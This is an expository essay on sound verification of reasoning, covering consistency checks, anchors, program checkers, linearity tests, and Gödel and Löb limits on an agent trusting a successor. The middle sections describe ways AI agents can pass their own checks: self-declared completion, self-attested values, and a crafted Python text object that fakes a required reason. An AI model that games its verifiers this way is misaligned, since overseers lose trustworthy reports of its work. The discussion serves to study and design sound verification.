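# Does sound verification of reasoning need more than internal consistency?

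## What sound verification means and what consistency can check

Verification of reasoning means deciding whether to accept a claim by examining the argument for it. A referee does this with a mathematical proof, an auditor with a set of accounts, and a type checker with a program. The *verifier* is the person or procedure that accepts or rejects the claim, and the *subject* is the agent, model or program whose reasoning the verifier examines. Often the easiest check is to look for contradictions, such as columns that don't add up or a witness whose story changes. It is hard to judge how much consistency is worth, because a perfectly consistent story can still be false.

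Large language models, the text-generating systems behind most current AI products, have made the question important in practice. In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) start with a user who receives an argument they could not have produced, such as a long derivation or the audit of a long schedule. The user cannot tell whether to accept the argument just by reading it. Asking the model to explain itself does not solve the problem, because an explanation can be plausible without describing how the model reached its answer.

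The problem is worse when no person reads the work. In *Bounded Loops*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) study harnesses, the software that runs an AI agent in a loop and decides when to stop. They observe that in the most widely used frameworks, a step ends when the agent reports that it has finished. One of their examples is a harness that the AI company DeepSeek published in August 2026. Its documentation describes completion as "worker self-declaration" and leaves an independent evaluator for later. In *Correct Is Not Governed*, Salas (2026) treats an agent's report of completion as another claim that needs evidence.

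### Soundness, completeness and the two error rates

A verifier's *false-accept rate* is the probability that it accepts something defective, and its *false-reject rate* is the probability that it rejects something correct. *Soundness* means that the verifier rejects false claims, either always or except with a small stated probability. *Completeness* means that it accepts true claims that are properly argued.

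Either property is easy to get alone. A verifier that rejects everything is sound but useless. Salas encountered this in practice with a rule he wrote to stop work that relied on incomplete documents. In its first test outside the setting where he wrote it, the rule blocked every incomplete set of documents, but also every complete one.

Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2025), in *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, give the definitions a form that suits step-by-step arguments. Their verifier is a function *h* that takes a problem and a list of steps, and returns YES if the last step follows legitimately from the problem and the earlier steps. To judge a whole argument, one runs *h* on the first step, then on the first two, and so on, and accepts only if every answer is YES. For a given problem, *h* is sound if it accepts no faulty argument at all, and complete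 to a stated degree if it accepts at least that share of the correct ones. "Correct" here means belonging to a set that a trusted reference reasoner would produce, so even the definition leans on something outside the subject. (Logicians use the same word for something else: a deductive system is sound when every sentence provable in it is true.)

When the verifier relies on chance, Zhang and colleagues require it to accept a false claim with probability at most δ, and a true claim from an honest model with probability at least 1 − γ. Suppose an organiser wants to know whether a conference schedule is free of conflicts, which means meeting *J* requirements about speakers and rooms. The organiser picks one requirement at random and checks it against fixed records. A schedule with any conflict violates at least one requirement, so the check exposes it with probability at least 1/*J*, however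 persuasive the model's argument is. With 100 requirements, that probability can be as low as 1 per cent, but a conflicting schedule survives 300 independent draws with probability at most 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent.

The words "however persuasively" make soundness a stronger requirement than a low average error over some collection of arguments. Balcan and colleagues explain that the average is weaker because a subject that learns of a rejection can alter the offending step and try again. If a verifier passes 1 per cent of faulty arguments, and a subject submits a hundred faulty ones whose chances of passing are independent, at least one gets through about 63 per cent of the time. The altered arguments may also differ in kind from those used to measure the 1 per cent.

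*Bounded Loops* measured how often its checking programs passed finished work that the team had deliberately damaged in known ways. After a round of repairs to the programs, they passed none of 209 damaged items, which puts the false-accept rate below about 1.8 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. When the team damaged the work in new ways and left the programs unchanged, the rate was 23.3 per cent. A false-accept rate therefore applies only to a particular verifier and a particular population of errors, and it can rise sharply when the errors change.

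The two kinds of mistake are rarely equally serious. A system that accepts a wrong step (a false accept) goes on to build on it, whereas one that refuses a right step (a false reject) can usually ask for another attempt, as Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Verify to Amplify*. Their framework lets a designer limit the number of false accepts. If the limit is zero, the verifier must refuse any step it isn't certain is right, which can lead it to refuse many right steps. In some of their examples, allowing one more false accept eliminates an arbitrarily large number of false rejects.

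### A road and a faulty ruler

Three towns, A, B and C, lie along a road. A to B is 10 km, B to C is 15 km, and A to C is 25 km. An agent measures all three distances with a ruler that reads 10% too long, and reports 11, 16.5 and 27.5 km. The verifier has never seen the road, but knows that the two short distances must add up to the long one. The reported distances pass this check, since 11 + 16.5 = 27.5.

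This check will always pass, because if *a* + *b* = *c*, then *ka* + *kb* = *kc* for any scale factor *k*. Adding more towns gives more sums to check, but they will all be correct too. Measuring again with the same ruler gives the same figures. If the verifier then learns from another source that A to B is 10 km, it can reject the report of 11 km. If the only error is one of scale, dividing the other two reports by 1.1 corrects them as well.

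*Internal consistency* is agreement among the subject's own answers, steps or beliefs, judged without any other source. A *consistency check* uses only the relations among the subject's own outputs, as the sum does. An *anchor* is a value, computation or observation that the verifier uses and the subject does not control, such as the known 10 km.

The sum check still catches some errors. If the agent had misread one stretch and reported 11, 18.5 and 27.5, the sum would have failed. It would also have failed if the ruler had added a flat kilometre to every measurement, since the reports would then have been 11, 16 and 26. The check cannot catch an error that preserves the relation it tests, such as multiplying every distance by 1.1.

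Surveyors face this problem when they check a traverse, a chain of measured lines and angles. If the traverse loops back to its starting point, any gap between the start and the computed end reveals a mistake. NPTEL's *Closed Traverse*, a lesson from an Indian programme of online engineering courses, warns that such a loop tests the consistency of the measurements but cannot reveal systematic errors in length. A badly scaled tape produces a loop of the wrong size that still closes. The lesson describes a traverse that ends at a second known point as preferable because it can reveal these errors. The 1994 survey manual of the US Army Corps of Engineers (USACE) similarly says that a traverse lacks checks on its accuracy until surveyors connect it to an established network.

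The road example also helps distinguish three properties that people often confuse. An argument is *valid* if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are. A set of claims is *consistent* if all of them could be true at once. A conclusion is *true* if things are as it states. The total of 27.5 km follows validly from "A to B is 11 km" and "B to C is 16.5 km", and the three claims are consistent, but all three are false. A conclusion can also be true by luck. Incorrect reports of 12 and 13 km add up to the correct total of 25 km, and someone who infers 25 km from counting 25 bends in the road reaches a true conclusion without a valid argument.

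The same distinctions apply to automatic checkers of written reasoning. *VeriCoT* (2025) describes a program that tests a language model's steps for logical consistency and sorts the failures into contradictions, steps that the premises don't support, and steps that it cannot translate into logic. Unsupported steps were the most common. A checker that looked only for contradictions would have missed them, since a plausible invention need not contradict anything. Translation into logic can also silently change a claim, so that a valid derivation answers a different question from the one a person asked. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, calls the result a "confidently wrong certificate".

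### What a failed check proves and what a passed one does not

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, state the general form of a consistency rule: if some inputs stand in a relation *P*, then the true answers to them must stand in a relation *Q*. The verifier finds inputs that satisfy *P*, collects the subject's answers and checks whether they satisfy *Q*. If they do not, at least one answer is wrong, and the verifier can tell this without knowing any of the true answers. For example, a forecaster that gave Argentina a 50 per cent chance of winning the 2026 football World Cup had to give it at least a 50 per cent chance of surviving the group stage. If it gave less, at least one of the two forecasts was wrong, but the rule did not show which.

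Consistency checks are a strong tool when the system being tested outperforms its verifier. Fluri and colleagues applied them to Leela Chess Zero, a chess program far stronger than any human player. Rotating or reflecting a board without pawns or castling rights leaves the game the same, so the program's evaluation should not change. Even a novice can see that two very different evaluations of the same position cannot both be right. On 200,000 such positions, the evaluation (on a scale from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win) changed by more than 0.05 in 20.2 per cent of cases and by more than 0.5 in 0.09 per cent. A deliberate search for bad cases found up to nine times as many as random sampling, which is a reason to be cautious about a low failure rate on ordinary inputs.

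(They describe their approach as favouring soundness, by which they mean that every violation it finds is a real error. That is a promise about rejections. The soundness of a verifier, as defined above, is a promise about acceptances.)

No comparable conclusion follows when *Q* holds, because many false answers may satisfy it as well as the true ones. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) measures violations with scores that equal zero exactly when the required relation among the forecasts holds. A forecaster that assigns 50 per cent to every event and 50 per cent to its opposite scores zero on the test that the two sum to one, even though its forecasts give no information about which events will happen.

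Passing a check can still be evidence, and its strength depends on how often wrong answers pass. Suppose a set of answers is as likely to be right as wrong, and right sets always pass. If one wrong set in five also passes, a pass raises the probability that the set is right from 50 to 83 per cent. If every wrong set passes, as with the ruler, the probability stays at 50. Real models seem to fall between these two cases. *From Form(s) to Meaning* (2024) compared a language model's answers to the same questions across languages and found them more consistent where the model was correct than where it was incorrect. The result is old and covers a single model, and part of the agreement arose because the model got the question right in each language separately. Even so, it counts against the view that consistency carries no information.

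### Self-checks, cross-agent checks and external checks

The checks in use fall into three families, depending on who or what supplies the two sides of the comparison. In a *self-check*, the subject supplies both sides. It measures the road again, rereads its own proof, or answers the same question twenty times so that the verifier can take the most frequent answer. In a *cross-agent check*, another agent supplies one side by answering independently, arguing the opposite case, or asking questions. An *external check* compares the subject's work with an anchor, such as a known distance, the result of running a test, or the verdict of a proof assistant (a program that checks formal proofs line by line).

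A check labelled external may not be external. Suppose the verifier asks the agent with the faulty ruler for a reference length, and the agent answers 11. Comparing the agent's measurement with that answer looks like an external check, but it is worthless because the agent supplied the reference. This is a *self-attested check*, a check on a value that the subject can set regardless of the truth. Bhardwaj and colleagues found three in their own software. One relied on a record of which checking program had run, but that program supplied the entry itself.

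Their remedy for the agents they supervise is to have the task's author list, before a run starts, the files that the agent may never write, including the checker's code and reference data. This gives *structural independence*: the subject cannot alter the checker or the data it relies on. They do not claim that it also gives *statistical independence of errors*, which means that the checker is no more likely to be wrong where the subject is wrong. The two may still share a source of error, as when two surveyors work separately but use rulers from the same bad batch.

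A cross-agent check also needs a competent verifier. *Trust but Verify* (2026) had one language model question another and then accept or reject its answer. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult expert questions, the accuracy of these verdicts fell to near chance. The paper attributes this to the verifier lacking the knowledge to judge the replies.

### Whether consistency can ever certify truth

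Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that no amount of agreement can establish that an answer is true. They say repeated sampling, confidence scores and models acting as judges all measure the internal state of AI systems, not their correspondence with the truth. These methods can detect symptoms of unreliability. But if training has built an error into a model, every sample will reproduce it, so taking more samples won't reveal it.

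The opposing view is that the ruler example is persuasive because it uses a weak set of relations. For a program that should return every whole number unchanged, the rule *f*(*x* + *y*) = *f*(*x*) + *f*(*y*) allows any scale factor, *f*(*x*) = *kx*, as in the road example. Adding the rule *f*(*xy*) = *f*(*x*)*f*(*y*) requires *kxy* = *k*²*xy*, so *k* = 0 or *k* = 1. Together, these relations among the program's own outputs exclude every function except the right one and the one that always returns zero. Program checkers use relations of this kind to test a program through its own answers to randomly chosen inputs.

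Someone who holds the first view can reply that the verifier had to know beforehand which relations the right function satisfies, and did not learn this from the subject. That is correct, but anchors have to be trusted too. *Survey Accuracy*, a page of guidance for army engineers, states that true values are rarely known. Surveyors estimate accuracy from loops that close, or from earlier points "assumed to have some degree of reliability". Comparing 11 km with a recorded 10 km is also a test of whether two sources agree. It exposes the faulty ruler because the recorded distance was measured with a different one.

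## When consistency settles the answer and when it does not

A consistency check accepts any set of answers that satisfies certain relations, so whether it is sound depends on which false sets the subject could produce. The sum check on the road is sound if the agent can only misread a single distance, but not if the ruler may also have the wrong scale.

Let *S* be the collection of all sets of answers that the subject could produce, and let *R* be the relations that the verifier tests. The check is sound exactly when no false member of *S* satisfies *R*, since the subject could produce any such member and the check would accept it. This general rule is a *uniqueness condition* because, when it holds and each question has one right answer, only the true member of *S* can pass. If the verifier chooses its tests at random, the condition becomes that each false member of *S* passes with probability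 at most some small δ.

A verifier can therefore strengthen *R* by testing more relations or adding anchors, or narrow *S* by preventing the subject from fitting its answers to the test.

### Flipping every answer

An easy way to prove a check unsound is to find a change that turns any passing set of answers into a different passing set. Multiplying every distance by 1.1 was one such change. Negation provides another. Suppose a verifier requires the probabilities that a subject gives to a claim and to its opposite to sum to one:

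*p*(*x*) + *p*(not *x*) = 1.

Now replace every probability *p* with 1 − *p*. The new sum is (1 − *p*(*x*)) + (1 − *p*(not *x*)) = 2 − 1 = 1, so the flipped answers pass too. A subject that is 90 per cent sure a bridge will hold and 10 per cent sure it won't is exactly as consistent as one with the figures reversed. The same is true of a thousand questions answered perfectly and a thousand answered perfectly wrongly. (Contrast-consistent search, a method for finding what a language model represents as true, uses this rule and so inherits the ambiguity.)

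Testing more laws of logic rules out this particular flip. Suppose A is true and B is false, which makes "A and B" false. Flipping all three is contradictory, because "A and B" becomes true while A is false. But if a subject flips A and B and then works out "A and B" from the flipped values, the answers will still be consistent. If ten claims are independent, so that any combination of true and false is possible, then 2¹⁰ = 1,024 tables of answers obey every law of logic, and only one of them is true. Testing further laws does not reduce that number, but one trusted value reduces it to 512.

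In Sudoku, the relations are much tighter. Swapping every 1 with every 2 in a correctly filled grid gives another grid that obeys the rules, so the rules alone do not determine the digits. The printed clues are the anchors, and a properly made puzzle has enough of them that only one complete grid fits. Consistency then settles the cells without clues, which are most of the grid, and anyone can verify a finished grid without having the solution.

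### Checks that the subject can answer for itself

Tighter relations don't help if the subject can set the tested value to satisfy them. Bhardwaj and colleagues define this fault exactly. A check on a subject *s* extracts some value *f*(*s*) and passes *s* if the value meets a criterion *Q*. The check is self-attested if *s* can set *f*(*s*) regardless of whether *s* has the property the check is supposed to test.

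Such a check is unsound. Suppose a subject lacks the property and sets *f*(*s*) to any value that meets *Q*. (Some value must meet *Q*, or the check would never pass anything.) The check then passes even though the subject lacks the property.

It is hard to notice when the thing being checked controls the value the check relies on. For example, the team's own software required every passing verdict to carry a written reason. It enforced this rule by stripping the blank spaces from both ends of the reason and testing whether anything remained. The software was written in Python, which lets a programmer define a new kind of text with its own stripping operation. A checking program could therefore return an empty text whose stripping operation produced "looks-fine". The rule accepted it, and the software recorded the work as done with no reason attached.

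The team fixed the check by applying Python's built-in stripping operation, which the object cannot replace. A stricter criterion would not have helped, because the object could have produced twenty words if the rule had required them. Requiring that the text exist, which is the remedy for checks that missing work satisfies, would not have helped either, because the text did exist. The test for the original rule had passed all along because it called the same operation on the same object as the rule did.

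Another of their tests ran an installer against a simulated system that reported success for every installation, including a kind that many real systems refuse. When the team rewrote the test, the old installer failed five of the new test's seven cases. Two commercial AI agents found these faults while auditing a release, and the team reproduced each one by hand. This is good evidence that self-attestation can recur in unrelated parts of one system, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

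### Program checkers and hidden coin flips

A subject that chooses its own answers can still be unable to pass a check if it does not know which answers will pass. Blum and Kannan (1989) turned this into a general method in *Designing Programs That Check Their Work*. Arora and Barak (2007) explain the motive in their textbook, *Computational Complexity*. No procedure can decide, for every program, whether it is correct on all inputs, but a second program may be able to test the first program's answer on a single input, partly by running the first program on other inputs.

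A *program checker* for a task tests a program's answer on a given input. It accepts the answer with probability at least 2/3 if the program is correct on every input, and with probability below 1/3 if the answer is wrong. Repeating the check and taking the majority verdict can make both error probabilities as small as desired.

The standard example uses graphs, which are sets of points with lines between some of them. Two graphs are *isomorphic* if renumbering the points of one turns it into the other. A ring of six points is not isomorphic to two separate triangles, although every point has two lines in both. No known method for deciding whether two large graphs are isomorphic is guaranteed to be fast in every case.

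Suppose a program reports that the graphs *G*₁ and *G*₂ are not isomorphic. The checker tosses a coin to choose one of them, renumbers its points at random to get a graph *H*, and runs the program on *G*₁ and *H*. The program should answer "isomorphic" if the coin chose *G*₁ and, consistent with its first report, "not isomorphic" if the coin chose *G*₂. The checker repeats this with new tosses and random renumberings, and accepts the report only if every answer is the expected one.

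When the two graphs differ, a correct program passes every round. Now suppose both graphs are the same ring of six with different numbering, so the first report was wrong. Renumbering either graph at random gives a random numbering of that ring, so *H* gives no information about the coin flip. Whatever method the program uses, its answer fits the coin with probability 1/2. It passes *k* rounds with probability 2⁻ᵏ, which for 20 rounds is less than one in a million. Even a program that correctly answers "isomorphic" every time fails whenever the coin chose *G*₂, because that answer contradicts its first report.

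Strictly, the coin is an external anchor, but it contains no information about the graphs. It works by narrowing *S*. A program has to guess if it cannot see the coin, but could always produce a fitting answer if it could. Arora and Barak also describe a protocol for the same problem that stays sound when all the coins are public, but it requires the party being questioned to solve a problem that seems harder than comparing graphs. A program that only compares graphs may therefore not be able to take part.

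If the program first reports "isomorphic", the checker alters the graphs little by little and uses the program's answers to work out the renumbering. For instance, it can attach a distinctive tail to one point of *G*₁ and try the same tail on each point of *G*₂ until the program reports a match, then fix that pair and move on to the next point. Once it has the full renumbering, the checker compares the graphs line by line, which requires no trust in the program.

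The guarantee covers one answer on one input. It does not extend to a program that is right about *G*₁ and *G*₂ but wrong about some of the renumbered graphs. The checker may reject such a program's correct answer, although the rejection shows that the program has a fault.

Arora and Barak prove that a problem has a checker whenever it has an interactive proof (a protocol in which a verifier questions a prover) whose prover needs only the ability to solve that same problem. Examples include computing the permanent, a quantity defined on a square table of numbers, and deciding the truth of logical formulas with alternating "for all" and "there exists", where the checker builds on the sum-check protocol. These problems have enough mathematical structure for the verifier to generate related questions that constrain a wrong answer. A question about whether a contract is enforceable has no comparable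 structure. A verifier can reword it, but cannot guarantee that the subject won't recognise the question and repeat its mistake.

Arithmetic is an easy case. Multiplying a quotient by the divisor should return the original number, so one multiplication is enough to check a division. After Intel's Pentium processor gave wrong results for some divisions, Blum and Wasserman (1996) proposed in *Reflections on the Pentium division bug* that suites of such checkers be built into hardware and software to run alongside normal computation.

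### The linearity test

In the road example, the sum check left only the scale undetermined, and one known distance fixed it. *Self-testing/correcting with applications to numerical problems* (Rubinfeld, Luby and Blum, 1994) studies the same combination of a consistency check and known values for programs. Its best-known tool is the Blum–Luby–Rubinfeld linearity test.

The simplest case is a function that takes a string of *n* zeros and ones and returns a single zero or one. Strings are added position by position, with 1 + 1 = 0. A function *f* is *linear* if *f*(*x*) + *f*(*y*) = *f*(*x* + *y*) for all strings *x* and *y*. Moshkovitz (2016) proves in *Linearity Testing* that every linear function picks out certain positions in the string and returns 1 if they contain an odd number of ones. Each choice of positions gives a different function, so for strings of length 64 there are 2⁶⁴ linear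 functions, or about 18 billion billion.

The test draws *x* and *y* at random, runs the program on *x*, *y* and *x* + *y*, and checks whether the first two answers add up to the third. Every linear function passes every time, even if it is not the function the program is supposed to compute. For other functions, Bellare, Coppersmith and colleagues study how the probability of rejection depends on the *distance from linearity*, *d*, in *Linearity Testing in Characteristic Two*. This distance is the smallest fraction of inputs whose outputs would have to change to make the function linear.

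In this setting, each round of the test rejects with probability at least *d*. For each linear function *L*, let *c*(*L*) be the fraction of inputs on which the program agrees with *L*, minus the fraction on which it disagrees. A standard Fourier analysis on strings of bits shows that the program passes one round with probability ½ + ½ Σ *c*(*L*)³, and that Σ *c*(*L*)² = 1, with both sums over all linear functions. The largest *c*(*L*) belongs to the nearest linear function and equals 1 − 2*d*. The sum of cubes is at most the largest *c*(*L*) times the sum of squares, so it is at most 1 − 2*d*. The program therefore passes a round with probability at most ½ + ½(1 − 2*d*) = 1 − *d*. If *d* is 0.05 or more, it passes 100 rounds with probability at most 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6 per cent.

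After the program passes the test 100 times, the verifier has good reason to think it is close to some linear function, but no reason to think that function is the right one.

To find out about the member, the verifier needs some inputs for which it knows the right output, perhaps from a slow program that it trusts. Suppose the program is at distance *d* from linearity and the nearest linear function, *L*, is not the right one, *T*. Two different linear functions disagree on exactly half of all inputs. The program can agree with *T* on the half where *L* and *T* coincide, and also on some of the inputs where it departs from *L*, which make up a fraction *d*. So it gives the right output on at most ½ + *d* of all inputs, and it survives *k* randomly drawn known values with probability at most

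(½ + *d*)ᵏ.

For *d* = 0.05 and *k* = 20, this is 0.55²⁰, or about one chance in 156,000. The bound does not depend on the length of the strings, so twenty known values are enough whether the family has a thousand members or 2⁶⁴.

The twenty values would catch far fewer wrong programs without the linearity test. A program that is wrong on one input in ten gets all twenty right with probability 0.9²⁰, or about 12 per cent. The same program is at distance 0.1 from linearity, so it passes 100 rounds of the linearity test with probability at most 0.9¹⁰⁰, about 1 in 38,000. The twenty values are still needed to reject programs that pass the linearity test but compute the wrong linear function.

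This works only if the program is fixed before the verifier draws the known values. Twenty values cannot single out one member of a family of 2⁶⁴, because at least 2⁴⁴ members agree with all of them. A wrong program chosen beforehand is very unlikely to be among those members. But a program given the twenty inputs first could choose a wrong member that fits them all, just as a program given the result of the coin flip could pass the graph check.

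Consistency can also repair some errors. If a program is close to a linear function *g*, one can compute *g*(*x*) without relying on the program's answer at *x*, by running the program on a random *y* and on *x* − *y*, adding the two answers, and taking the majority over repeated draws. An MIT course handout covers the case where the program differs from *g* on at most 1/8 of inputs. Each of the two runs is wrong with probability at most 1/8, so each sum is right with probability at least 3/4, and the majority soon becomes reliable as draws are added. If the program differs from *g* on a fraction *d* = 0.05 of inputs, each sum is wrong at most one time in ten, and a majority of eleven is wrong about 3 times in 10,000. But the method recovers *g* even when *g* is the wrong linear function, in which case it replaces the program's few accidentally correct answers with wrong ones.

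### When every local check passes

The linearity test is powerful because it spreads its questions over all possible inputs. Verifiers of long arguments often check each step only with its immediate neighbours. *S* may then contain answers that pass every such check but contradict one another when the steps are further apart.

Suppose four towns, A, B, C and D, surround a lake, and surveyors have measured the climb between neighbouring towns. The climb is 20 metres from A to B, 30 from B to C, 15 from A to D and 25 from D to C. A fifth town, E, lies between A and B, and its measured climbs of 5 and 15 metres agree with the 20 from A to B. These three towns form the only triangle on the map. But C is 50 metres above A by way of B and 40 metres above A by way of D. Checking one, two or three neighbouring towns at a time cannot reveal this discrepancy, which appears only when the measurements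 around the whole lake are checked together.

*Local verification cannot detect non-transportability* (Mishra, 2026) applies this to AI agents that carry a finding from one setting to another, such as a drug's effect from one group of patients to the next. Each setting is a point on a map, and a line joins two points if some group of people allows a direct comparison. The evidence is a measured difference for each line, and an agent reaches its conclusion by adding up the differences along a path. All paths between any two points give the same total exactly when each point can be assigned a value so that every measured difference equals the difference between the values at the two ends of its line. This can fail even if the differences around every triangle sum to zero. The evidence then has what topologists call a non-zero *cohomology class*, meaning that the differences do not sum to zero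 around some hole in the map.

The evidence splits into a part that comes from a single assignment of values, a part that makes some triangle fail, and a *harmonic* part, which sums to zero around every triangle but not around every longer loop. If evidence passes every local consistency check, it still passes them all after a harmonic part is added, but two longer paths now disagree. To detect the disagreement, a verifier has to add up the evidence around whole loops.

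The result depends on a particular definition of a local consistency check. The check examines only a small piece of the map, and it must pass whenever some assignment of values would explain that piece. Mishra acknowledges that the second requirement is essential to the result. A check that flagged any large difference might detect the harmonic part, but it would also flag real differences. The mathematics is standard, so the claim about AI depends on whether the verification that agents use fits the definition. Mishra counts panels of models that deliberate over an answer as local checks. That seems too broad, since comparing the conclusions of two complete paths is a check around a loop, and Mishra's own simulated panel does this, declining to answer when three sampled paths disagree.

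Comparisons can disagree in this way without anyone making a mistake. Suppose a drug works better in younger patients, and one comparison happened to include young patients while the next included old ones. Both can be accurate for the people they measured and still be inconsistent with the other comparisons. When Mishra removed this variation between patients from the simulation, the harmonic part fell to about 10⁻¹⁵, which is rounding error.

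Local checks are also enough on some maps. Mishra constructs a network of 15 currencies with 30 quoted exchange rates. Among the major currencies, triangles fill every loop, so a trader who checks that the rates in every triangle multiply out correctly has checked every loop. In the full network, some triangles are unusable because their three trades cannot take place at the same time, which leaves five independent loops that triangle checks cannot test. Missing evidence makes such loops harder to detect. In a simulated map with 21 independent unfilled loops, deleting 40 per cent of the comparisons left an average of 8.9, so the sparser evidence looked more coherent.

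Even checking every loop would not meet the uniqueness condition. If the instrument at C reads 5 metres too high, every path to C gives the same answer, 5 metres too high, and all the loops close. Mishra proposes recalibrating against a single setting whose true value is known. To do this, someone would have to know the height of A, and also bring the instruments from C and the other towns to A and test them there.

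All of Mishra's evidence comes from simulations. The theory as stated covers only claims with numerical values, and it assumes the map is already correct. Mishra proposes testing the theory on published network meta-analyses, which compare medical treatments through chains of trials. For about two decades, statisticians in that field have looked for loops that fail to close.

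## Whether a reasoner can certify its own reliability

In most of the cases so far where consistency was enough, the verifier had information that the subject did not supply, such as twenty trusted values or the result of a hidden coin toss. A reasoner might hope to do without outside information by studying its own method and showing that it leads only to truths. Logicians have theorems that mostly settle whether a formal system can do this. Philosophers still disagree about whether we can show in a similar way that eyesight, memory and measuring instruments are reliable.

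### Gödel's theorem and Löb's theorem

A *formal system* is a set of axioms and rules of inference precise enough for a machine to check whether any list of formulas is a proof. Peano arithmetic, or PA, is the standard system for the whole numbers. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* explains, Kurt Gödel gave every formula and proof a code number, which turns questions about what a system can prove into questions about numbers. A system *F* with enough arithmetic can therefore express claims about its own proofs. Here □*A* stands for the claim that *F* proves *A*, and ⊥ stands for an absurdity such as 0 = 1. The claim that *F* is consistent is then ¬□⊥, or "*F* does not prove 0 = 1".

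Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. With ⊢ for "proves" and ⊬ for "does not prove":

*F* ⊬ ¬□⊥, if *F* is consistent.

A certificate of reliability would have to go further and establish that everything *F* proves is true. *F* cannot express this in a single sentence, because no formula in its language picks out exactly the true sentences, a result usually credited to Alfred Tarski. It can express it for one statement at a time, as □*A* → *A*: if *F* proves *A*, then *A*. Logicians call claims of this form *reflection principles*. In 1955 Martin Löb published the theorem that determines which of them *F* can prove:

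*F* ⊢ □*A* → *A* if and only if *F* ⊢ *A*.

In other words, *F* can establish that a proof of *A* would be trustworthy only when it can prove *A* anyway.

One direction is trivial, since a system that proves *A* also proves that anything implies *A*. The other direction uses three properties of provability, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* lists. If *F* proves *A*, it also proves □*A*. *F* proves that if *A* → *B* and *A* both have proofs, so does *B*. And *F* proves □*A* → □□*A*. Now suppose that *F* proves □*A* → *A*. Gödel's method for building self-referring sentences yields a sentence *L* such that *F* proves

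*L* ↔ (□*L* → *A*).

1. *F* proves that *L* implies □*L* → *A*, so it also proves □*L* → (□□*L* → □*A*).
2. It proves □*L* → □□*L*, and therefore □*L* → □*A*.
3. By supposition it proves □*A* → *A*, and therefore □*L* → *A*.
4. But □*L* → *A* is equivalent to *L*, so *F* has proved *L*, and hence □*L*.
5. From □*L* and step 3, it proves *A*.

Gödel's theorem follows if *A* is ⊥. The formula □⊥ → ⊥ is another way of writing ¬□⊥, so a system that proves its own consistency also proves 0 = 1.

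### Consistent systems that prove falsehoods

The theory *D* is Peano arithmetic (PA) with the added axiom that PA is inconsistent. If *D* contained a contradiction, PA could refute the added axiom and so prove its own consistency, which Gödel showed it cannot do unless it is inconsistent. So if PA is consistent, *D* is too. But the added axiom is then false, so *D* proves that some number codes a proof of 0 = 1 in PA when no such number exists.

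No search of *D*, however long, would find a contradiction, yet *D* proves false statements. For each particular number, *D* correctly proves that the number does not code a proof of 0 = 1 in PA, but it also proves, falsely, that some number does. It even proves its own inconsistency, because every proof in PA is also a proof in *D*.

The uniqueness condition from the previous section explains why. The axioms of PA describe the ordinary whole numbers, but they also describe *non-standard models*, which have extra "infinite" elements that come after all the ordinary numbers. The added axiom is true in some of these models, where one of the extra elements serves as the missing proof. *D* lacks *1-consistency*, which a system has if it never proves a false claim that some number passes a mechanical test.

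A consistent system with enough arithmetic never proves its own consistency, but an inconsistent one does, because it proves every statement. Such a proof therefore shows that the system is inconsistent, and a verifier who accepted these systems on the strength of it would accept all the inconsistent ones and no others.

A change of definition can hide this limit. In 1936 J. Barkley Rosser proposed counting a number as a proof of *A* only if no smaller number codes a proof of not-*A*. For a consistent system, this leaves the list of theorems unchanged, and the system can then prove that it has no proof of 0 = 1 in Rosser's sense. The system already has a proof that 0 ≠ 1, with some code number *m*. Rosser's definition excludes any proof of 0 = 1 with a larger code number, so the system only has to check each number up to *m*. It has not shown that no larger number codes a proof of 0 = 1 in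 the ordinary sense.

### What the theorems leave open

Gödel and Löb ruled out a guarantee that covers every proof in advance. Their theorems don't limit the checking of a written proof, because a machine can always check it line by line. If one mathematician gives another a proof of *A* in PA, the second can check it and conclude *A* without any reflection principle. Proof kernels, the small programs at the centre of proof assistants, rely on this.

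People can also argue for a system's consistency from outside it. In 1936, Gerhard Gentzen proved that Peano arithmetic (PA) is consistent by using induction that extends beyond the whole numbers, up to an infinite ordinal called ε₀. PA cannot prove that this induction is valid, so Gentzen's proof gives a reason to trust PA only to people who accept the induction. Some useful systems are too weak, or too different, for Gödel's incompleteness theorems to apply. For example, the elementary theory of the real numbers, with addition and multiplication, is complete, and a mechanical procedure can decide every statement in it.

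### Approving a successor

Löb's theorem makes it hard for an agent that acts only on proofs to delegate. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described the problem in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). Suppose an agent is deciding whether to build a successor, and both reason in the same system *T*. The successor will take an action *b* only after proving in *T* that *b* is safe. The first agent can see this from the design, so it knows that any action the successor takes will be provably safe in *T*. To approve the successor, it must conclude from this that the action will be safe, whatever the action turns out to be. The inference from "provably safe" to "safe" is a reflection principle, and by Löb's theorem *T* can prove it only for actions that *T* already proves safe.

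The first agent could ask to see each proof before the successor acts, but then it would not have delegated anything. It could try to work out the successor's actions beforehand, but this is unrealistic if the successor is more capable. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes the same difficulty for an agent that wants to trust its own future self, because to an agent that is part of the world, its future self is another part of the environment.

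An agent can approve a successor that uses a weaker system, but a line of agents can't continue this way indefinitely. An agent whose system includes the reflection principles for *T* can approve a successor that reasons in *T*, but that successor can approve only agents that reason in systems weaker than *T*. A line that starts ten levels up runs out of levels after ten generations. A line that starts at an infinite level also ends after finitely many generations, because every strictly descending sequence of ordinals is finite.

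Yudkowsky and Herreshoff constructed infinite sequences of agents in which each can justify activating the next and none falls below a fixed deductive strength. In one construction, system *n* trusts system *n* + 1 on condition that *n* does not encode a proof of a contradiction in standard set theory. Each condition can be proved separately, but the systems cannot prove them all at once, which blocks Löb's argument. However, the first system proves that set theory is inconsistent. Like *D*, it is consistent but wrong about a matter of fact, unless set theory is in fact inconsistent.

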